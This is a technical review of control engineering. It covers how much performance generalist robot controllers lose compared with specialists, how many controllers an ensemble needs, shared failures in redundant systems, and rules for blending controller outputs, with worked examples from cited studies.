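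*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) studied a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. Four programs each generated one type of map: scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular passages, and layouts assembled from tiles. The researchers trained one specialist for each type and a combined controller on all four. Every controller trained for 100 million steps, so the combined one had about a quarter as much practice on each type as the specialist did. They repeated the training three times and tested each controller on 1,000 maps of every type.

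| Map type | Goal reached, specialist | Goal reached, combined | Collisions, specialist | Collisions, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Maze | 75.1% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Irregular passages | 96.9% | 97.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Tile layouts | 93.4% | 93.2% | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Jestel and colleagues write that the combined controller's success rate matched or narrowly exceeded the specialists' on three of the four map types, but by their figures it did better on two and trailed by at most 0.4 percentage points on the others. It collided more often than the specialist on all four, at an average of about 2.2% against 1.4%. Its success rate stayed close to the specialists' despite the extra collisions because it ran out of time less often. The difference in collisions is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may be partly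 chance, although it appears on every map type.

Some specialists did far worse on map types they weren't trained on. The specialist trained on scattered obstacles drove straight at the goal and collided in 96.7% of mazes.

Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, varied the cameras on a drone that flies through a room full of obstacles. Their generalist trained with one to four depth cameras, which measure distances, pointing in random directions. Each specialist trained with one fixed layout. Over eight layouts, the generalist reached the goal in 93% of simulated flights and crashed in 5%, while the specialists reached it in 95% and crashed in 3%. The penalty is only two percentage points on either measure, but the generalist crashed about two thirds more often. Against specialists with a different network design and a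 single camera, the generalist did about as well, and both crashed in 8% of flights.

Neither navigation study compares how quickly the generalist and the specialists reached the goal, so the cost in speed is unknown.

The evidence for walking robots is weaker. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, report that a single controller for a four-legged robot on eight types of terrain rivals the best specialists. But in their test, the competing method completed none of its 30 attempts at the obstacle course. It had been developed for a different robot, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much performance a controller loses by being general.

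### What decides the size of the cost

Training a controller on too narrow a range of conditions can hurt performance as much as training it on too wide a range. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three range widths for a humanoid robot walking at a commanded speed. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found a similar pattern on simulated robots. Narrow randomization often improved performance when the plant differed from the one in training, but wider randomization could undo the gain. The best width depended on the task and the learning algorithm.

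Randomization sometimes barely reduces performance. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that controllers trained with and without it performed about equally well in simulation, though those trained without it were slightly slower.

The performance a controller loses by being general also depends on whether it can identify its context. Eschmann and colleagues compared their quadrotor network, which infers the drone's behaviour from its recent flight, with a controller trained for one small drone. On a fast figure of eight, the typical distance from the intended path was 0.19 metres for the generalist and 0.17 metres for the specialist. The generalist therefore had about 12% more error, but it could also fly many other drones.

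Ferede and colleagues also gave their generalist its last few commands, a history of the drone's states, or the drone's true physical parameters, but none of these clearly improved its results. This is surprising, because a controller that has the drone's parameters should not have to compromise between different drones. They suggest that the network may have needed longer training, different training settings or a better description of the drone.

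Results from Konstantaropoulos and colleagues support the last of these explanations. Their network learned much better from a compact description of how each motor moves and turns the drone than from a full list of physical parameters.

Rehberg and Alexis found that a network may also need help using the information. Their generalist receives a mask, a map of the directions its cameras cover. During training, it also had to reconstruct the mask and the measured distances from its internal signals.

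- The full version reached the goal in 88% of flights and crashed in 8%.
- Without the mask and the reconstruction task, it reached the goal in 76% and crashed in 12%.
- With the mask but without the reconstruction task, it reached the goal in only 66% and crashed in 10%.

The mask alone reduced crashes slightly but left more flights unfinished. These averages cover all numbers of cameras in training, so they differ from the figures in the comparison with specialists.

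The wheeled robot benefited most from information about its route. When Jestel and colleagues gave a controller trained on all four map types directions from a path planner, its average success rate rose from 90.2% to 98.9%. In mazes, it rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. Memory without the planner raised the average only to 93.5%. However, the planner needs a map, so a robot in an unknown building cannot use it.

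The choice of training tasks can matter as much as their number. Green and colleagues attribute much of their controller's success to two changes in how it received new tracks. The first was to stop placing gates at random, which often produced tracks that were impossible to fly or of little use for training. The new program instead draws random points, fits a smooth closed curve to them and places gates along the curve. It rejects tracks whose gates are too close together or too near the edge of the space. When the researchers went back to random gates, the controller's score (success rate divided by lap time, averaged over the test tracks) fell by half.

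The second change concerns when to replace a track. For each track in training, the algorithm calculates the rank correlation c between the reward and time over the last 600 rewards. A value near zero means that the reward has stopped rising or falling, so the track has little left to teach. At each update, the algorithm replaces the track with probability

1 / (1 + 1000 c²)

Replacement is certain if c is 0 and has a probability of about 9% if c is 0.1. In a separate comparison, this rule raised the score by about 10% over keeping the same tracks, while replacing tracks at random lowered it by 3%. The score combines success with speed, so it does not show how much of each improvement came from fewer crashes rather than faster laps.

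A generalist also takes more computing time to train than a specialist. Green and colleagues trained theirs for 500 million simulation steps, about two hours on one graphics card, and found no significant benefit from training longer. Their single-track controllers stopped improving after about 25 million steps, so twenty of them could be trained in the same number of steps. Ferede and colleagues gave their generalist no more training than each specialist, which may explain part of its disadvantage. Eschmann and colleagues needed about 34 hours on a laptop to train the 1,000 specialists that their generalist imitates, and less than two hours to train the generalist to imitate them.

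The size of the network seems to matter less in these cases. When Green and colleagues trained their generalist further on a single track, it flew faster laps than a specialist trained from scratch. The network is therefore large enough to fly any one of these tracks faster than it does as a generalist, although it may be too small to store the fastest path for all of them. The further training took only about 23% as many updates as training a new specialist, so an engineer who already has a generalist can add specialists with far less training.

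## Choosing the specialists: coverage, number and shared failures

Another specialist is useful only if it works in situations where the rest of the ensemble fails, however easy it is to train. Whether it does depends on how its training differed from theirs, how finely the specialists divide the operational domain, and whether they share weaknesses.

### Specialising by context, requirement or training method

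The most direct way to specialise is by context. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained lane-keeping controllers for a simulated car under different conditions, such as heavy rain at noon or a clear sunset. In each controller, a neural network estimates from a camera image how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and a PID controller converts this into a steering angle. Each network learned from about 90,000 images.

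Controllers trained in different contexts don't always learn different skills. In one test, the controller for heavy rain at noon and the one for heavy rain at sunset performed almost equally well. Having both adds little coverage, although either could probably stand in for the other.

Engineers can also specialise controllers by requirement. All the controllers train in the same contexts, but each has a reward with different weights. One cruise controller might lose many points for leaving a short gap, and another for driving slowly. The controllers in SIEGE differ in both reward and learning algorithm.

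Giving the controllers different rewards can help when no single weighting produces the right behaviour, as with the patrol drone that has to divide its time between two sites and its base. If one controller earns a high reward at the first site and another at the second, each flies to its own site and stays there, so neither meets the specification by itself. If a supervisor switches between them every three steps, the drone spends one step at the base and two at a site each time, which is the best possible result. The ensemble's coverage therefore depends on its supervisor, so engineers can't work it out from its members' coverage.

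A third option is to keep the contexts and the reward the same and vary the learning algorithm, the network design or the sample of training data. Ghosh and colleagues did this by training four networks on overlapping sets of game levels. No controller has a region of its own, and engineers don't know in advance where each will be strong. This approach mainly protects against a poor training run. Falsification trials on the three learned cruise controllers of Song and colleagues showed that controllers for the same task can differ greatly.

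The data can also come from different sensors. In *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, Lee, Wang and colleagues built three networks for a one-fifth-scale car. Each network can drive the car by itself, one using GPS data, one the left camera and one the right. Each also estimates how uncertain its command is, and the car follows the least uncertain command. When a sensor fails, its network's uncertainty should rise, and another network takes over.

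### Gain scheduling in flight control

Aircraft engineers specialised controllers by context long before anyone trained one in simulation. The force from a control surface, such as the elevator, depends on dynamic pressure, which is proportional to air density and the square of airspeed. At twice the speed and the same altitude, the same small elevator movement produces about four times the force. A gain that suits slow flight may therefore be far too high for fast flight.

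In gain scheduling, engineers choose several flight conditions and design a set of gains for each. During flight, the control system measures the dynamic pressure and interpolates between the nearest sets. *Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control* (Fekri, Athans and Pascoal, 2006) describes this as a widely used method for aircraft and jet engines.

The plant x′ = x + b·u shows why the number of design points matters. Let b range from 1 to 4, so that the ideal gain 1/b falls from 1 to 1/4. Suppose engineers calculate the ideal gain only at the two ends and interpolate linearly between them. At b = 2.5 the interpolated gain is 0.625, and each step multiplies the error by about −0.56, which is barely better than the worst-case factor of 0.6 with a single shared gain. With a third design point at b = 2, the factor is never worse than −0.125.

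Gain scheduling requires a measurement that reveals the context. Aircraft can measure dynamic pressure, but a car may have no sensor for the grip of the road ahead or the wear of its brakes. Multiple-model adaptive control, the family that includes Rantzer's controller, instead infers the context from how the plant responds. Sometimes a person identifies the context, as with the aircraft systems for reducing turbulence loads that Fekri and colleagues mention. These systems often have settings for several levels of turbulence, and the pilot can choose one. In turbulence more extreme than the designers anticipated, the pilot typically disconnects the system and flies by hand.

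### How many controllers a range of contexts needs

A load or a speed can take infinitely many values, so engineers cannot design a controller for each. For linear plants, *Multiple Model Adaptive Control, Part 1* (Anderson, Brinsmead and colleagues, 2000) proved that a finite number of controllers is enough if the uncertain parameters stay within fixed limits, the plant changes continuously with them, and each individual plant has a controller that works well for it.

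The proof uses the Vinnicombe distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how differently two plants behave in a feedback loop. A controller with stability margin m stabilises the plant it was designed for and every plant less than m away from it. Each controller therefore covers a neighbourhood of plants, and finitely many neighbourhoods can cover a bounded range.

Good performance requires smaller neighbourhoods than stability alone. Suppose that the loop's behaviour with a new plant may differ from its behaviour with the design plant by at most a fraction r, in the measure that Anderson and colleagues use. It is then enough for the distance between the plants to be less than

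m · r / (1 + r)

With r = 0.25, this is a fifth of the stability margin.

When only one parameter is uncertain, engineers can place the controllers in order along its range. They start at the lowest value and choose the highest design point whose controller still covers it. They then calculate the highest value that controller covers, place the next controller so that its coverage begins there, and repeat until they reach the top of the range.

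Anderson and colleagues tested a set of 21 controllers for an unstable plant whose response to commands is uncertain by a factor of 40. Each controller is designed for a response 1.2 times as strong as the one before it, and has to handle plants up to about 10% stronger or weaker than its own. To check stability, the researchers divided the distance to these plants by the stability margin at every frequency. A ratio below 1 guarantees stability, and the ratio never exceeded about 0.62. A simpler check, with a single distance and a single margin for all frequencies, gave ratios of up to 5.6 and could confirm only the first 11 controllers. Engineers who rely on the simpler check could therefore add controllers they do not need.

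This plant doesn't need an ensemble if its response is known, because one can take a single design and divide its gain by the strength of the response. Anderson and colleagues chose it to illustrate the method, which is more useful when a parameter affects the plant in a more complicated way.

The proof fails if engineers know only that the plant's response at each frequency lies within a band. If the response at each of 20 frequencies can be near either the top or the bottom of the band, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, different plants, and no two of them fit into the same neighbourhood if each neighbourhood is half the size of the original set. Each added frequency doubles the number of plants, so no finite number of these neighbourhoods can cover the set. A finite set of controllers might still work, but its existence is no longer guaranteed. Anderson and colleagues restore finite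 coverings by assuming that the plant's response dies away at a known rate and weakens at high frequencies. An ensemble can therefore have a coverage guarantee for named variations, such as load or speed, within known limits, but not for every change that might happen to a plant.

Fekri and colleagues let the required performance determine the number of controllers. They design the best single controller for the whole parameter range, then calculate the best performance possible at each parameter value if that value were known. An engineer chooses what fraction of this ideal performance each specialist must reach. Starting at one end of the range, the procedure widens an interval until its best controller only just meets the target. It then starts a new interval with a new controller and repeats the process until it has covered the range.

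The example has two carts joined by a spring, with a second spring between the second cart and a wall. A random force pushes the second cart, and the controller has to hold that cart still by pushing the first, so it acts through the spring between them. That spring's stiffness may be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.75, and the controller must also tolerate a delay of up to 0.05 seconds. The performance score A describes how well the controller resists slow disturbances. A steady push of one unit moves the second cart by roughly 1/A.

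| Guaranteed share of the performance possible with known stiffness | Controllers needed |
|---|---|
| 5.1% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

Adding a second controller makes by far the largest difference. The best single controller scores 50.75, and each of the four specialists scores 694.5, or 13.7 times as much. Going from four controllers to nine raises the guaranteed share by only another 20 percentage points.

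The four intervals are 0.25–0.40, 0.40–0.64, 0.64–1.02 and 1.02–1.75. Their widths differ, but each upper limit is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the lower one. The 21 controllers of Anderson and colleagues are also spaced by a constant ratio. This spacing also suits the system x′ = x + b·u, because the worst-case factor by which the error shrinks per step depends only on the ratio between the largest and smallest b. If that ratio is 9, one fixed gain needs 21 steps to bring the error below 1%. With a perfect supervisor, two gains need 7 steps, four gains need 4 and nine gains need 3. A controller that knew b exactly would need one step.

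The score in the cart example overstates the practical benefit, because it concerns slow disturbances. Fekri and colleagues predict that, under the random force, the typical movement of the second cart would be 2 to 5 times smaller with the specialists than with the single controller. Both figures assume that the right specialist is in charge.

The number of controllers can grow quickly when several parameters are uncertain. If load, speed and road grip each needed four intervals, a complete grid would have 64 cells. Fekri and colleagues recommend studying the best single controller first to see which parameters matter enough to justify the extra complexity. They also found that adding a sensor or actuator can sometimes make a single controller good enough.

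Engineers could use a similar procedure for learned controllers. They would train a separate controller at each of many points in the domain to estimate the best possible performance there, as Benjamins and colleagues did. They would then split the domain wherever a shared controller fell too far short of that estimate. The number of specialists would be based on simulated results, not a mathematical guarantee.

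### Ensembles with and without gaps

An ensemble jointly covers a context if at least one of its members is safe there. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues get four cases by combining this property with bias, their term for a controller doing much better in some contexts than in others.

| | Members jointly cover the domain | Members leave gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Biased members | A good supervisor can find a safe controller in every context | Some contexts have no safe controller except the fail-safe one |
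| Members without a strong bias | Most members are safe in most contexts, so the choice matters less | No way of combining the members is likely to help |

The researchers set up three of these cases for their simulated car. For the first, they trained 15 controllers, each under a different set of conditions, and tested the ensemble under those conditions. For the second, they tested the same 15 controllers in the full domain, which has 140 combinations of weather and time of day, road type, and distance to the car ahead, or 700 in a scenario where the distance to pedestrians also varies. For the third, they trained 15 new controllers on random samples from the full domain.

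The first two cases use the same controllers, so whether an ensemble has gaps depends as much on the domain as on its members. A set of specialists that covers a city in summer may leave gaps in winter. Engineers who extend the domain therefore need to check coverage again, even if they don't change any controllers.

Broad training data does not guarantee coverage either. Controllers trained on about 90,000 images each gave good results in the steering task, but the results were worse when they also had to avoid cars and pedestrians. Combining fifteen controllers cannot make up for a skill that all of them lack, but the results improved after the researchers trained a new set on about 150,000 images each.

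### Coverage without a backup

Redundancy means that another controller can take over when one fails. An ensemble with exactly one safe specialist for each context has full coverage but no redundancy. If each of ten specialists fails in 1% of runs in its own context, the ensemble fails in at least 1% of runs, so it is no more reliable than a single controller with that failure rate.

Each of the four specialists for the two carts keeps the carts stable well beyond the interval it was designed for, so the specialists' working ranges overlap more than their design intervals do.

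| Specialist for stiffness | Keeps the carts stable for stiffness |
|---|---|
| 0.25–0.40 | 0.25–0.73 |
| 0.40–0.64 | 0.25–1.01 |
| 0.64–1.02 | 0.43–1.58 |
| 1.02–1.75 | 0.69–1.75 |

For most values, at least two of the specialists keep the carts stable, and between 0.69 and 0.73 all four do. Above 1.58 only one does, so switching to any other specialist would make the system unstable. The best single controller keeps the carts stable over the whole range and could serve as a backup above 1.58, although it resists disturbances less well.

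Where two controllers do cover the same context, the benefit depends on whether they fail in the same runs. Suppose that each fails in a run with probability p. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability p². More generally,

P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the controllers always fail together. For p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the result is 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, about eleven times the independent value. Once one controller has failed, the chance that the other fails too is about 11% instead of 1%.

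More reliable controllers do not solve this problem. With p = 0.001 and the same correlation, both fail with a probability of about 0.0001, which is a hundred times p². When p is small compared with ρ, this probability is close to ρ·p, so a second controller can make failures only about 1/ρ times rarer (ten times in this example), however reliable the two are. Even this improvement requires a supervisor that always finds the working controller.

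The correlation has to describe failures within one context. Over a whole domain, the failures of a wet-road specialist and a dry-road specialist may be negatively correlated, because each fails where the other succeeds. That is good for coverage, but on a wet road still only one controller works.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers studied the same problem in programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. With three versions, the system gives the right answer if any two do. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

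In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately developed programs fail independently. Programmers from two universities worked independently from one specification to write 27 programs, each of which was run on a million test inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but the number of inputs on which more than one failed was substantially higher than independence would predict.

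Knight and Leveson concluded that failures were not independent for the problem they had set, but did not extend this conclusion to all programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

The Eckhardt–Lee model, published in 1985, explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. It assumes that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. The program's overall failure probability p is the average of θ over all inputs. Two independently written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

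P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance replaces the term ρ·p(1 − p) in the earlier formula, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose it rains on 10% of drives, and each of two controllers fails on 10% of rainy drives and never on dry ones. Each controller then fails on 1% of all drives. If their failures in the rain are independent, both fail on 1% of rainy drives, which is 0.1% of all drives. That is ten times p², the rate expected if their failures were independent across all drives, because both controllers fail only in rain.

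Two different development methods can find different inputs hard. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the failure probabilities for the two methods, and p₁ and p₂ are their averages, then

P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. A camera-based controller and a radar-based one may fail together less often than two camera-based ones, because fog affects radar much less than it affects cameras.

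Engineers usually cannot confirm by testing that very reliable controllers fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) makes this argument about separately written programs. Suppose two controllers each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. If the correlation between failures is only 0.01, this happens about once in a million hours. A test of 100,000 hours would probably contain no joint failure in either case, so engineers could not use it to tell whether the failures are independent.

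According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost was a major obstacle to building many versions of a program, but people have started to experiment with the method now that large language models can write the programs. Training in simulation also makes extra controllers cheaper, since another network needs computing time but no new team of engineers.

### What learned controllers have in common

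Running the same network on two computers protects against a broken computer but not against a bad network, because both copies give the same wrong answer to the same input. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* similarly notes that hardware parts that wear out physically tend to fail independently, so spare parts can greatly improve reliability, but that the same does not automatically hold for design faults.

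Separately trained networks can share faults through their training data. If no training set contains images of fog, all the networks may fail in fog. A shared simulator can cause the same problem. For example, the simulator for all six MonoRace drone networks left out errors in the camera-based position estimate.

Specialists can also fail together because they share sensors. When the MonoRace drone's accelerometer gave false readings, a backup network would have received the same wrong position estimate as the first network, so it could have helped only if it could fly without that estimate.

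Controllers can also share a badly chosen reward. MathWorks' cruise-control reward has no term for the gap to the car ahead. Engineers could train a hundred controllers on it with different algorithms and data, and none would be rewarded for restoring a safe distance.

A comparison by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues suggests that controllers with similar training add little redundancy. They tested ensembles of 1, 5 and 15 controllers, all trained on random samples from the same domain. In the steering task, the share of runs without a violation was only 3% higher with 15 controllers than with one, although false alarms became much rarer. If failures had been independent and the supervisor had always found a working controller, 15 controllers should have prevented nearly all violations. Shared failures may explain the small improvement, but the supervisor may also have chosen badly, so the result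 does not measure ρ.

Using different sensors removes only some of the common causes of failure. The three networks that Lee and colleagues built would not all fail if one camera broke, but low sun could blind both cameras at once. The networks also learned by imitating an expert driver, either a control program or an experienced person, and if they all imitated the same expert, they may have copied the same mistakes.

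A hand-made controller does not share training data or a reward with a learned one. In the parking task of Song and colleagues, the MPC controller kept working where two learned ones failed. An MPC controller can still share sensors with the learned ones, and it may also fail if its model of the plant is wrong.

### Common-cause failures in self-driving cars

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models shared failures in four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. One design has three complete driving systems, called channels, and two simple voters. The voters accept a command if at least two channels roughly agree, and otherwise start an emergency stop. The other three designs have a main driving system, a fallback and one or more components that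 check whether the driving is safe.

In the model, every complex component, such as a channel or a checker, fails about once in 100,000 hours. Some failures affect one component, and the rest have a common cause and affect several at once. A failed component either stops producing output or produces wrong output. Wrong output is especially dangerous in the voting design, since two channels with the same wrong command can outvote the correct one.

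When Drago and colleagues raised the share of independent failures from roughly 80% to 95%, all four car designs stopped working sooner on average, although one might expect the opposite. The chance that a car would eventually end in a safe stop rather than a dangerous state hardly changed.

More independence can shorten a system's life, as a rough calculation shows. Let λ be each component's failure rate and q the share of failures that are independent. Three components then have individual failures at a total rate of 3qλ and common-cause events at a rate of (1 − q)λ. The combined rate, (1 + 2q)λ, rises with q because one common-cause event replaces several separate failures. If λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the first failure comes after about 38,500 hours on average with q = 0.8, and after about 34,500 with q = 0.95.

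Common causes can still be dangerous despite this result. The model includes no repairs, so a car keeps driving with a failed component for as long as its design allows, and separate failures accumulate over thousands of hours. A real car might be taken to a workshop after the first failure. In a one-hour drive that starts with two working channels, with λ = 0.00001 per hour and q = 0.875 (the middle value in the study), the probability of two separate failures is about 8 in 100 billion. The probability of a common-cause event is about 1 in 800,000, some 16,000 times as high. If every such event disables both channels, nearly all double failures in a well-maintained car would come from common causes.

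The failure rates are also preliminary estimates agreed with an industry working group, and Drago and colleagues have not checked the model against real cars. The model's comparisons between designs are therefore more useful than its absolute numbers.

The study also shows that making channels different has a disadvantage, because two working channels may choose different safe commands. For instance, one may pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. Drago and colleagues varied how often such disagreements prevent a majority. When this happened once in a million hours, the voting design was among the designs that kept working longest. When it happened once in 10,000 hours, which is ten times as often as a single channel fails, the voting design stopped working soonest and had the lowest safety of all the designs over the period they examined. Every such disagreement triggered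 an emergency stop, and they assumed that 15% of these stops end dangerously.

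## Blending the controllers' outputs

An ensemble that covers its domain still needs a rule that turns several outputs into one command. Blending lets several controllers influence each command, so an error in one may shift the command only slightly. But blending can also produce a command that no controller proposed, and that command may be worse than any of the proposed ones.

### Four blending rules

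Let n controllers propose the commands u₁ to uₙ. The simplest rule is the plain average:

u = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

If one of five steering controllers jams at 30 degrees while the others steer straight ahead, the car steers at 6 degrees.

A weighted average can give more influence to controllers that have been accurate. Nobody knows during the drive which command would have been best, but engineers can score predictions instead. Each specialist then comes with a model of the plant it trained on, and Lᵢ adds up the errors that model i has made in predicting the real plant's next measurements. The weights and the command are

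wᵢ = exp(−η Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−η Lⱼ) and u = Σ wᵢ uᵢ

where η is a positive number that sets how strongly errors count. With η = 1, a controller whose total error is 3 higher than another's gets about 5% of the other's weight.

For a majority vote, engineers first divide the range of commands into bins, because continuous outputs almost never match exactly. SIEGE, the framework for ensembles of learned controllers, then uses this rule:

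u = average of all uᵢ in the bin that contains the most outputs

A single jammed controller has no effect as long as most of the others agree. But the bins can distort the result. Suppose each bin is 1 metre per second squared wide, and five controllers output braking values of 0.2, 0.4, 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1. Only the two lowest values share a bin, so the car brakes at 0.3, although three of the five values were at least 1.9.

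In a mixture of experts, a neural network called the gate computes the weights from the current state s of the plant. *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems* (2025) gives the general formula, and *CMoE* (2026), which concerns walking humanoid robots, computes the weights with a function called softmax:

u = Σ gᵢ(s) uᵢ(s), where gᵢ(s) = exp(zᵢ(s)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(s))

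Softmax turns the gate's raw outputs zᵢ into positive weights that sum to 1. A gate can react as soon as the measurements change, without waiting for prediction errors to add up. However, it needs training of its own, and its weights may be poor in states unlike those it was trained on.

The weights can differ between parts of the machine. *RPG* (2026) describes a fighting humanoid whose gate weights the experts separately for the upper and lower limbs. The researchers trained the experts first, froze them, and then trained the gate with a reward for smooth and stable motor torques. If the experts and gate learn together, the gate may give one expert nearly all the weight. The ensemble then acts almost like a single controller but still needs the computation of several. *LooperMuscle* (2026) calls this "gate collapse" and counters it with a training term that balances the experts' average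 weights.

### When averaging reduces errors

Suppose each controller's command is the ideal command plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors then has a variance made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² (1/n + (1 − 1/n) ρ)

Averaging four controllers with independent errors halves the typical error. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging four controllers reduces it by only 21%, and averaging a hundred reduces it by 29%. For positive ρ, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², regardless of the number of controllers. Correlation limits redundancy in a similar way, but there it affects how often controllers fail together rather than how large the error is.

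Averaging also does not remove errors that all the controllers share. If a badly mounted camera makes every network steer one degree too far left, the averaged steering command will also be one degree too far left.

### Why a blend of good commands can be bad

The variance formula assumes that there is one ideal command and that every controller aims for it. When a car approaches an obstacle, there may be two ideal commands. If one controller steers 20 degrees left and another 20 degrees right, averaging their commands sends the car straight into the obstacle.

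A majority vote would choose a side, but the car could still zigzag into the obstacle if the majority changed from step to step. Another option is to blend probabilities instead of commands, as *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) does for experts that choose among separate actions. At the obstacle, this would give left and right a 50% chance each and straight ahead none. The car would then have to keep to its first choice.

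Averaging can also fail when there is only one ideal command. Take the plant x′ = x + b·u and its two specialists, with a gain of 1 for b = 1 and a gain of 1/3 for b = 3. Averaging their commands gives a gain of 2/3. At b = 3, each step then multiplies the error by 1 − 3·(2/3) = −1, so the plant oscillates forever. Weighting the specialists 1/4 and 3/4 instead gives the best shared gain, 1/2, which halves the size of the error at every step for both values of b.

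Averaging is safe if every controller's output lies in the set of safe commands and that set is convex, meaning that it contains every command on the straight line between any two of its members. Both failures violate this condition. The condition also makes any convex combination safe, which is a weighted average whose weights are not negative and add up to 1.

At the obstacle, both outputs are safe, but the set of safe commands has a gap in the middle. With the two gains, the set has no gap, but one output lies outside it. For b = 3 and a positive error x, the error shrinks only for commands between −2x/3 and 0. The specialist for b = 1 proposes −x, and averaging this with the other specialist's −x/3 gives −2x/3, which is exactly on the limit.

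For linear plants, the condition can hold throughout a run. If the next state is A·x + B·u, blending the controllers' commands blends the resulting next states with the same weights. If the region of safe states is convex and each controller keeps the next state inside it from any state in the region, then any convex combination of their commands does too, even if the weights change at every step. The argument does not apply when an obstacle makes a hole in the region of safe positions, because the region is then not convex.

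A blend of controllers can be safe and still fail at its task. Suppose one controller flies a drone to a landing pad a metre to the left, with u = −(x + 1), and another flies it to a pad a metre to the right, with u = −(x − 1). Their average is u = −x, which makes the drone hover between the pads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists such unintended resting points and commands that cancel each other out among the reasons blends are hard to verify. Proving that a blend is safe may also require the cautious controller to take over earlier than necessary, which reduces performance.

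Engineers can easily guarantee that a blend stays within the actuators' limits, because those limits usually form a convex set, but staying within them is a much weaker property than safety. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (Tatari, 2026) blended a learned steering controller, weighted at 12/13, with model predictive control (MPC) in a simulated car at 15 metres per second. In normal driving, the blend's typical distance from the path was 1.71 centimetres, compared with 1.67 for the learned controller alone and about 2.8 for MPC alone.

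The blended command never exceeds the steering limit of 0.4 radians. But if the learned controller steers fully the wrong way and the MPC fully the right way, the car still steers the wrong way at 0.34 radians. The MPC has little influence in emergencies because the blending weight was set using a test of normal driving, in which the learned controller did better. Tatari found that the blend could weaken failures outside the training conditions but not prevent them.

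### Weighted Simplex

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, pairs a fast but unverified controller with a safe, verified one and switches to the safe one when the system nears an unsafe state. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two controllers' outputs in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019). They tested it on a one-tenth-scale car on indoor tracks. One controller was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other was a hand-written program that looked for lane markings and could only steer straight ahead or 30 degrees to either side.

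Neither controller was verified, and the lane program misjudged about one image in ten. *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, a related paper by Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues, presents weighting as a way to combine two unverified controllers, which the original Simplex design does not provide.

A simple reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights in steps of 0.05 and also set the speed v. Its reward was

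r = v·(1 − t)

where t is 0 if the camera sees both lane markings, 1/2 if it sees one, and 10 if it sees neither. The lane program ended up with a weight of about 5% on straight sections and 20% in curves. In a curve where the network steered 10 degrees and the lane program 30, the car would therefore steer 14.

The car left the track 60% less often with the learned weights than with the network alone, and 40% less often with fixed weights of 80% and 20%, which a person had tuned by trial and error. The car also drove faster on average with both blends than with either controller alone.

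Blending may not explain all of the improvement. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the single controllers at constant speeds but let the blended car slow down for curves, then sorted its excursions by speed. The blended car also drove its test laps on the track where it had learned its weights.

Running two controllers and a weighting rule also took longer, about 130 milliseconds per command compared with 80 for either controller alone. The car had to choose its steering command at least 9 centimetres before a turn, so the researchers calculated its highest safe speed as 0.09 metres divided by the computing time. By this formula, the extra delay reduced the limit from about 1.1 to 0.7 metres per second. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate occasional violations.

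Later work kept the blend but returned full control to the safe controller near danger. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use the rule

u = (1 − λ(s))·u_learned + λ(s)·u_safe

The safe controller's weight, λ, is near 0 in safe states and rises to 1 as the risk grows. A fixed weight of 20% could never give it full control.

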